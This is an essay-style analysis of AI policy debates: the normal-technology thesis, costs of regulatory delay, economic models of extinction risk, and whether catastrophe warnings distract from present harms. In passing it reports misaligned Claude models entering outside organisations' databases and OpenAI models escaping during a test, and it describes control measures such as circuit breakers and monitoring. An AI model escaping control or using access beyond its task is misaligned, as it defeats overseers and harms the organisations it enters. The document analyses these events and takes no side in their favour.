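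At one health system, a sepsis program gave staff about 30 false alarms for every real case. Drawing on a press report, Bjarnason's *AI in healthcare* explains that the program became useful only when the hospital gave it to a dedicated team, who checked its output and warned other staff. Elish and Watkins's *Repairing Innovation* (2020) similarly found that another sepsis program, at Duke University's hospital, disrupted working relationships, which staff had to repair before the program worked as intended.

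These cases are good evidence for the first premise, since the benefits came from reorganising the work and not from the software alone, but they count against the second. Hospitals used Epic's program for about four years before outsiders published a full test, whereas a company selling a new sepsis drug would have needed trials before its first sale. Fields where mistakes can kill adopt AI slowly only when someone has the power to demand evidence and uses it.

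### Intelligence and power

People who fear superintelligence expect a very capable AI to gain great power, so they look for ways to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that power. By power they mean the ability to change one's surroundings, which depends on tools and institutions as well as on thinking. Modern people can alter the planet's climate and would seem superintelligent to their distant ancestors, though both have much the same brains.

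The proposed methods of control are mostly familiar. An AI system should have access only to what it needs for its task. Circuit breakers should stop it when it crosses a limit, and people should be able to reverse its actions. Simpler, more reliable programs can monitor more capable ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI working alone will greatly outperform people who use AI. They make two testable predictions: AI will not be meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human forecasting is already near the limit set by chance.

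Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, replied that there is no reason to expect that evolution on the African savanna produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim was never about biology. People forecast with polls, training and software, they said, and better AI would improve those too. That is a fair correction, but if people contribute less and less to the joint result, they could remain formally in charge while only approving what the AI suggests. Their essay warns of this "rubber stamp" when a human must approve every decision.

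"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind, because when astronomers gave it a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, further measurements could settle whether it would. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on choices people have yet to make.

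"AI as Normal Technology" doubts the risk because companies give a system important work only after it has done well at lesser tasks. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before it managed a factory.

The Claude incidents are a problem for this argument, because Anthropic's pre-release tests missed how misaligned Mythos 5 was. People later found and reduced the fault, which is consistent with the essay, but only after the model had entered a real company's database. Screening a model on lesser tasks works if the faults that matter show up in those tasks.

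### Resilience or restriction

A resilient society can absorb a shock and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which limits who may have powerful AI. By their definition, nonproliferation includes licences to build models, export controls on chips and bans on releasing model weights. It would also include Hinton's approval process if that process required a licence to release a model.

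"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing to explain why controls on the model don't work well. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used to sell a product or steal passwords. If the model refuses every such request, honest users lose a useful tool. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, the paper similarly proposes screening purchases of dangerous materials.

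They also think restriction creates dangers of its own. If everyone relies on a few models, a flaw in one exposes all its users, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A few companies would also gain a great deal of power, and outside researchers would find it harder to study the models.

Most of the resilience measures they recommend, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early-warning systems, would help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that others, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course, though changing course would be hard once a model's weights were public.

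A serious difficulty is that attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adapt. Suppose a water company takes 60 days to install a security fix. If criminals need 90 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, the company is safe. If AI lets them do it in one day, the company is exposed for 59 days. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools. A hospital can't use an AI that fails nine times in ten, but a criminal whose AI fails that often can still break into about 100 companies by attacking 1,000.

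Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can also use AI, to find flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks. This works well for large software companies, which can repair their products quickly. But the first premise is that technology takes decades to spread through ordinary organisations. That is reassuring about jobs, but if it is true, the defences will also take decades to reach those organisations, which is worrying for security.

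### Competition and the brakes on deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor treat careless competition as an old problem with known remedies. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after safety failures. They concede that social media went differently, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car.

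They don't expect countries to race to the bottom in AI safety either, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. In their view, the right comparison for AI accidents is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Governments raced to build weapons, but there was no such race in nuclear power, where local fears led to a strong backlash.

An AI agent on the internet doesn't fit this comparison well, since it can do damage far from where it runs. The organisations that Claude entered, for example, had nothing to do with the tests. The essay also leaves out military AI, where competition between states may be fiercest. When an interviewer on the podcast Capitalisn't asked Narayanan whether rivalry with China could overcome what has traditionally slowed technology down, he said it was "absolutely something to worry about".

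### When the developer is the first user

Hospitals may need decades to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day. The company's staff want to use the model and don't need a regulator's permission. If the model then helps to build a better one, the company can repeat the cycle without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

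In November 2026, the model evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR credited 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

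If AI had sped up only a third of the research, the overall speedup could not have exceeded 1.5 times, as in the 30-day project. So either coding makes up a larger share of AI research than of ordinary software work, or AI is already helping with more than code, though the difference may fall within METR's margin of error.

Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic was also two weeks away from selling shares to the public, which gave it a reason to welcome signs of rapid progress. But this doesn't show that METR's estimate is too high, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to check.

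The finding changed some forecasts. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that the *AI 2027* forecast had moved to later dates during 2025. The forecast now puts the most likely arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the AI's design. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and more likely so if self-improvement succeeded. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" some break with the past occurred, and named self-improvement as a possible cause.

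He was still not very worried about AI improving itself. A company might claim self-improvement when its AI had only tried many small adjustments and kept the ones that worked, which programs have done for years. Replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide would be a much larger achievement. Even that, he argues, would not by itself put everyone out of work, because firms and laws would still have to change. A speaker in *The AI Trilemma*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise pointed out that having the best model on a company's own servers is of limited use until armies, governments and businesses can deploy it.

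This reply is persuasive about jobs but weaker about safety. The guide places AI's risks at deployment, after development. OpenAI's models escaped during a test in July, and the escape did not depend on any product, customers or diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor could call such a test a form of deployment, but then deployment begins inside the laboratory, and controls that start with the customer come too late.

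### The record of 2026

Some of the best-known facts about AI's progress show what it can do but little about how its use is spreading. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan writes, "Model evaluation doesn't tell us if products are useful".

| Finding | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|
| AI has proved long-open mathematical results | Capability |
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Capability, and diffusion inside one company |
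| Reliability has improved much less than accuracy | The gap between capability and useful products |
| More than a billion people use AI | Access and early adoption |
| Hours of use, employment and productivity | Diffusion |

AI's progress in mathematics is the greatest surprise for proponents of this view. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the leaps of insight behind great discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

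The proof undermines the expectation that AI would overtake people in only a few intellectual fields resembling chess. It also shows the risk of basing an argument on what AI can't yet do, though the essay's main argument, about diffusion, mostly doesn't depend on such limits. The proof doesn't refute the claim about diffusion, because a mathematician can check a proof without a clinical trial or a change in the law.

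The best capability evidence for this view concerns reliability. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, and a company could use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30 per cent of the time, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others that measures reliability separately from accuracy. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

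A billion users is limited evidence of diffusion, because the count doesn't measure how much people use AI or what for. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Researchers estimated that it raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent, equivalent to a gain of about 25 per cent for each hour of use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on a given day. These figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are better evidence that diffusion began slowly than that it is still slow.

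On jobs, Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown since Hinton predicted about a decade ago that they would soon be almost extinct. His team also looked at companies that blamed AI for laying off software engineers and found that all of them were under financial pressure. He says translator employment has stayed roughly stable, though the 2025 essay listed translation among the few occupations with substantial job losses. An advocate of the view chose these examples, and they give little evidence about whether firms are hiring fewer beginners.

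How quickly AI changes employment might be the wrong test of whether it is a normal technology. The blog essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that arriving gradually doesn't make AI similar to earlier inventions. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but it is more concerned with whether AI will change what it means to be human. A technology could also spread slowly through offices and still give a few people or machines dangerous abilities.

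Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. The normal-technology view offers grounds for caution about expecting the same progress in every field, because experts in medicine or law often can't check an answer at once. The step from mathematics to AI research is shorter, since researchers can test many ideas on a computer.

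Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a longer forecast in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040, not far from Narayanan's expectation that people will have reorganised work around AI in a couple of decades. Yet Erdil also gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Someone who shares both estimates could plan a career as if AI were a normal technology, but a government that planned its defences that way would be ignoring a one-in-five chance of being wrong within about two years.

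## What caution costs

A government that prepares for dangerous AI gives something up whether or not the danger arrives. Some people think the losses would include lives. If AI could cure diseases, make goods cheaper or prevent car crashes, then rules that delay it would let some people die who would otherwise have lived.

Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley investor, gave this argument its best-known form in two 2023 essays. The first, published in June on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, divided people who want AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it. The second, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, followed in October. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes its claim that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. According to Fortune (2023),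 Andreessen also wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". 404 Media replied that he was attacking a straw man, since most of his targets like technology well enough.

A regulator who delays an AI product doesn't intend anyone's death, so "murder" is the wrong word, but the delay could still lead to many deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would eventually prevent only 1 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 620,000 deaths that could have been prevented.

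The firm still promotes the manifesto, and in January 2026 reposted a conversation about it between Horowitz and Andreessen (2023). Its political allies now rely more on arguments about competition. Leading the Future, a campaign group launched in 2025 with money from the firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. Sriram Krishnan, who ruled out an "FDA for AI", was a partner at the firm before joining the White House.

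Self-driving cars are the clearest case of lives lost by waiting. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in most of the futures they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. This is a good argument against demanding perfection from a product whose failures kill a few people at a time, but it doesn't apply to one whose first serious failure could kill millions. A licence for frontier models also need not cover driving software.

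### Nuclear power

The manifesto says that people invented the precautionary principle to stop the spread of civilian nuclear power, according to a passage reproduced by AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI. The principle holds, roughly, that people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. The manifesto's history is wrong, because the principle grew mainly out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where air pollution was a leading concern. Its complaint about nuclear power has more merit.

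Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data compares energy sources in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* She counts deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Biomass | 4.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
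| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. It would roughly double with the Chernobyl Forum's upper estimate of 4,000 deaths, but would still be far below the figure for gas.

Closing reactors has killed people. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that people then used less heating in cold weather, causing about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities by 2014. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated that Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced the reactors.

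It is less clear that regulation stopped utilities from building new reactors. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of building an American reactor more than doubled between 1971 and 1978. He attributed most of the rise to regulators tightening standards as the number of reactors grew, to keep the total risk from growing too. But demand for electricity also slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates added heavily to the cost of projects that took a decade to build. American utilities were cancelling reactors well before the accident at Three Mile Island.

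Later research also found a mixture of causes. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, made up most of the increase in building costs between 1976 and 1987. Workers on recent American projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation can cause some of this, for instance when a rule changes during construction. But South Korea, which kept building similar designs, also regulates its reactors, and Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that its building costs fell over time.

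The death rates also measure only the risk that remained under regulation, so they don't show how many people a lightly regulated industry would have killed. Chernobyl gives some idea, because its reactor lacked the kind of containment building that Western plants had.

Andreessen and Javorsky agree that the world lost something valuable when nuclear power stalled, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, she argues that the bomb and then nuclear accidents turned the public against a technology more than 600 times safer than oil, and that more care at the start would have preserved its benefits. Biotechnology had strict rules and still produced COVID-19 vaccines at record speed. If Javorsky is right about why nuclear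 power stalled, an early AI disaster could delay AI's benefits for longer than licensing would.

### Medicines

Drug lag is the delay between a medicine becoming available in one country and in another with a slower regulator. The American pharmacologist William Wardell popularised the term in the early 1970s. He compared Britain with the United States and found that drugs available in both had usually reached Britain first. A less visible harm is that some drugs are never developed because testing them would cost more than a company expects to earn.

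The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the whole loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that about 42 new chemical substances a year reached the American market before the 1962 amendments, which required proof that a drug worked, and about 16 a year after them. He used earlier trends to estimate how many would have arrived without the amendments, and concluded that the amendments accounted for the fall.

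He then asked whether the missing drugs would have been useless. He reasoned that if doctors had often been fooled into prescribing useless new drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs would have dropped as doctors learned they didn't work. He found little sign of such a drop. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

Sales are a weak test of whether a drug works, because patients often recover anyway and credit the drug. The US government assessed effectiveness more directly when it reviewed drugs that had been approved on safety evidence alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

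Peltzman's explanation for the fall was also incomplete. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s. It also fell about threefold in Britain, which had no law like the 1962 amendments, so something else was making new drugs harder to find in both countries. The amendments appear to have roughly doubled the cost of each new American drug on top of that.

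In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000 years. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. By the 2000s the lag behind Europe had largely reversed, and most new drugs reached American patients first.

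The case of practolol, a heart medicine sold in Britain, shows how hard it is to count the victims of delaying a drug or of approving it. Wardell argued that practolol could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Britain withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s because they had damaged patients' eyes and abdominal linings. Although practolol was a bad example, Wardell was right about the type of drug, since safer versions later saved many heart patients.

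These studies show that slow approval leads to deaths, but they give little support for abolishing the approval process. Peltzman studied the requirement to prove that a drug works, not the older safety law under which the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market. The 1992 reform kept the burden of proof on the company and cut the delay by paying for more reviewers. An AI regulator could do the same if it knew what evidence to ask for.

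### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, turned the dispute into a model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes everyone richer for as long as people use it but might kill them all. People should keep using it while

δ × v(c) ≤ g

and stop when v(c) = g/δ. Here g is how much a year of AI raises consumption, δ is the chance that it kills everyone during that year, and c is consumption per person. The term v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6.

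Jones supposes, for illustration, that g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent. When v(c) is 6, a year of AI brings a loss equal to 6 per cent of consumption (1 per cent times 6) and a gain of 10 per cent, so people should start using it. As they grow richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra goods, and they should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

The stopping date depends on how quickly extra income loses value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. The value of life, v(c), then rises so slowly that it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is 33 per cent.

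If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before. With today's consumption set at 1, the value of life becomes v(c) = 7c − 1. People should stop when this reaches 10, which happens when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. That takes four and a half years, by which time they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If δ is 2 per cent instead of 1, the yearly cost at the start is 12 per cent of consumption, which is more than the gain, so they should never start, whatever γ is.

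In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk when they switch the AI on. The table gives the highest chance of extinction they should accept.

| Value of γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same, with death rates halved | Unlimited wealth at once | The same, with death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

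When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling only a sixth above today's American level, so even unlimited wealth is worth little risk. Longer life has no such ceiling. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people will accept a much larger risk for that gain. Andreessen's argument is therefore much stronger for cures than for cheap goods. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster is 5 per cent. That is almost exactly the largest risk worth taking for growth alone when γ is 2, but far below the limit if AI also halves death rates.

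The second version compares using AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends the model to include the option of a pause. A coding error affected its results on when to pause, and a correction in August 2025 revealed cases in which some pause was best.

The benefits may also arrive more slowly than the dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain with weak links. Growth speeds up only once AI has automated nearly all the slow steps, but an attacker can do great harm by breaking a single link. If a shortage of places in clinical trials is holding back new cures, releasing a better AI model six months late may not delay any of them.

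Caution can also cost money instead of time. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's national income per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. It also assumes that spending a year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only people alive today.

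Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the US should spend at least 1 per cent of its national income, or more than $310 billion a year, which is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The weakest input is how much the spending would reduce the risk, since nobody knows whether safety researchers could use $310 billion a year well.

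### The best time to launch

Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, now argues against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive will eventually die anyway. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, the average person lives 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

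People could also wait for AI to become safer, though some would die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
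| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If an immediate launch carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year makes catastrophe about 2 percentage points less likely. But in the model 2.5 per cent of people die each year, and four fifths of them would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch. The gain and the loss from waiting are nearly equal, so the best delay is short.

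Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high. He gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, which implies about 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's people. That share would rise as today's population aged. With a death rate of 1 per cent, his formula gives a delay of about eight and a half years instead of eight months.

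The recommended delay is also usually longer if future years are valued less, and shorter if life afterwards is expected to be much better. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom advises reaching the necessary ability quickly, then pausing briefly before full use, once researchers can test the real system. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, let computing power build up for a sudden leap, or become permanent.

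The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the whole exercise is reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and assumes that people want only long and pleasant lives for themselves. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000. He also says that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss. Bostrom does state that he has set future people aside, and he notes his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if those people count.

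### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has a mild form and a strong one. Governments adopted the mild form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to this form. The strong form, in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something that might be harmful, as drug approval does.

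The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power might mean burning more coal, which also kills people. Holding back a medicine might harm the patients who need it. If any possible harm is enough to forbid a choice, the principle rules out building AI, because it might cause a catastrophe. It also rules out not building AI, because people might die of diseases it could have cured. Sunstein says people fail to notice this because they look at only one of the dangers.

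In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower version that does not forbid everything. Under it, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in disaster. The first condition fits advanced AI well, and the third does if a catastrophe is a realistic possibility. Andreessen and Bostrom deny that the second is met, because they think the safe option guarantees only that everyone now alive will die.

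Defenders of caution reply that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction. If humanity could otherwise survive for a million years, ten years would be 1/100,000 of that future, so delaying superintelligence by ten years would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 100,000.

The counter-reply is that this argument adds up years for humanity as a whole, but a later cure can't help someone who has already died. At today's rate, more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay. AI would not have saved all of them, but those it could have saved would lose the rest of their lives, as they would in an extinction.

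Both replies are correct, given whose lives each includes. Someone who gives future generations much weight should accept a long delay for a small gain in safety, while someone who counts only people alive today should want a shorter one. Even for people alive today, waiting years can still be best under Bostrom's own formula if safety research makes steady progress. If it makes none, launching at once is best in his model at every starting risk in the table, even 80 per cent. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how much safer each extra year would make AI, and nobody has measured that.

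## Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Bostrom and his critics disagree about how long to delay AI, but both focus on the danger of a future disaster. Critics concerned with present harms think this discussion is itself harmful because it draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

The argument became well known in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a six-month pause in AI development. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied as the authors of a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-made media. But they thought fear of imagined "powerful digital minds" had overshadowed these, and they listed three present harms that the letter ignored:

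- companies exploit workers and take huge amounts of data to build products that enrich a few firms;
- AI-made text and images reproduce prejudice and make public information less reliable;
- power is collecting in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

Their remedy was to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

The science writer Philip Ball revived the argument in September 2026, after two current or former Anthropic employees warned publicly of extinction. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) names fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations and political deepfakes as the dangers that urgently need laws. Ball thinks the people who warn of extinction are mostly sincere, but he cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who says such claims may create a smokescreen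 for real dangers whether or not anyone intends it.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, takes a milder view. In an Axios interview, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he says "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". But he complains that the subject leaves no room for "1,000 other things", such as the damage AI is doing to schools and how to encourage companies to use it to help workers instead of replacing them.

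These critics are making up to four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| What the warnings supposedly take away | What would test the claim |
|---|---|
| Public attention | Whether people worry less about present harms after hearing the warnings, and whether the news covers those harms less |
| Research money | Whether funders give less to work on present harms than they otherwise would |
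| Lawmakers' time | Whether legislatures pass fewer or weaker laws on present harms |
| Blame | Whether the public, courts and regulators hold companies less responsible |

### The premise the argument needs

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

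They find little evidence that talk of extinction causes the four effects. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, even though they played down the risks.

The second premise requires attention and money to be zero-sum, so that one danger loses whatever another gains. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because worry about one harm from AI may make people more interested in the others. They concede that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning prejudice out of training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute.)

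The critics don't need to assume that attention is strictly zero-sum. Suppose a parliamentary committee adds 40 hours of hearings on catastrophic AI. If all 40 come from hearings on fraud and bias, the loss is large, but there is still some distraction if only ten do and the other 30 come from hearings on farming and taxes. Answering the critics therefore requires measuring how much attention warnings of catastrophe take from present harms.

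Even if the trade-off were proven, it would not follow that anyone had made a mistake. If the chance of extinction is one in a billion, the committee probably wasted those ten hours. If it is 5 per cent, the AI researchers' median estimate, the hours were well spent, and one could equally complain that fraud distracts from extinction. Gebru and colleagues consider the larger danger hypothetical, so they think almost any attention to it is too much. Mollick takes it seriously and objects only to how much attention it gets relative to present harms.

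### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

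Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. This question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second study the researchers asked separately how likely each outcome was over the next ten years and how much it would matter. The third study used all three measures. The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

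| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2024) | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 American | 1,500 American, 1,500 British | 4,800 American |
| Capability, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Up 0.18 | Not asked | Up 0.12 |
| Likelihood, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Not asked | Up 0.36 | Up 0.07 |
| Impact, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Not asked | Down 0.42 | Up 0.11 |

Only the rise in the first study was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. That rise counts against the distraction argument, because people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of immediate harm. As one would expect, the existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Whichever headlines people had read, they rated immediate harms as more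 likely than existential ones.

Only the drop of 0.42 in the second study supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The drop did not appear in the third study. The figures reported there suggest a plausible range from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any real drop among Americans is probably small. Half of the second study's participants were British, and nobody has repeated the experiment with British people alone.

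The experiments test what individuals think just after reading a few lines. They can't show what happens after months of such news, or how a foundation divides its budget. They also added headlines without removing any, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens in institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

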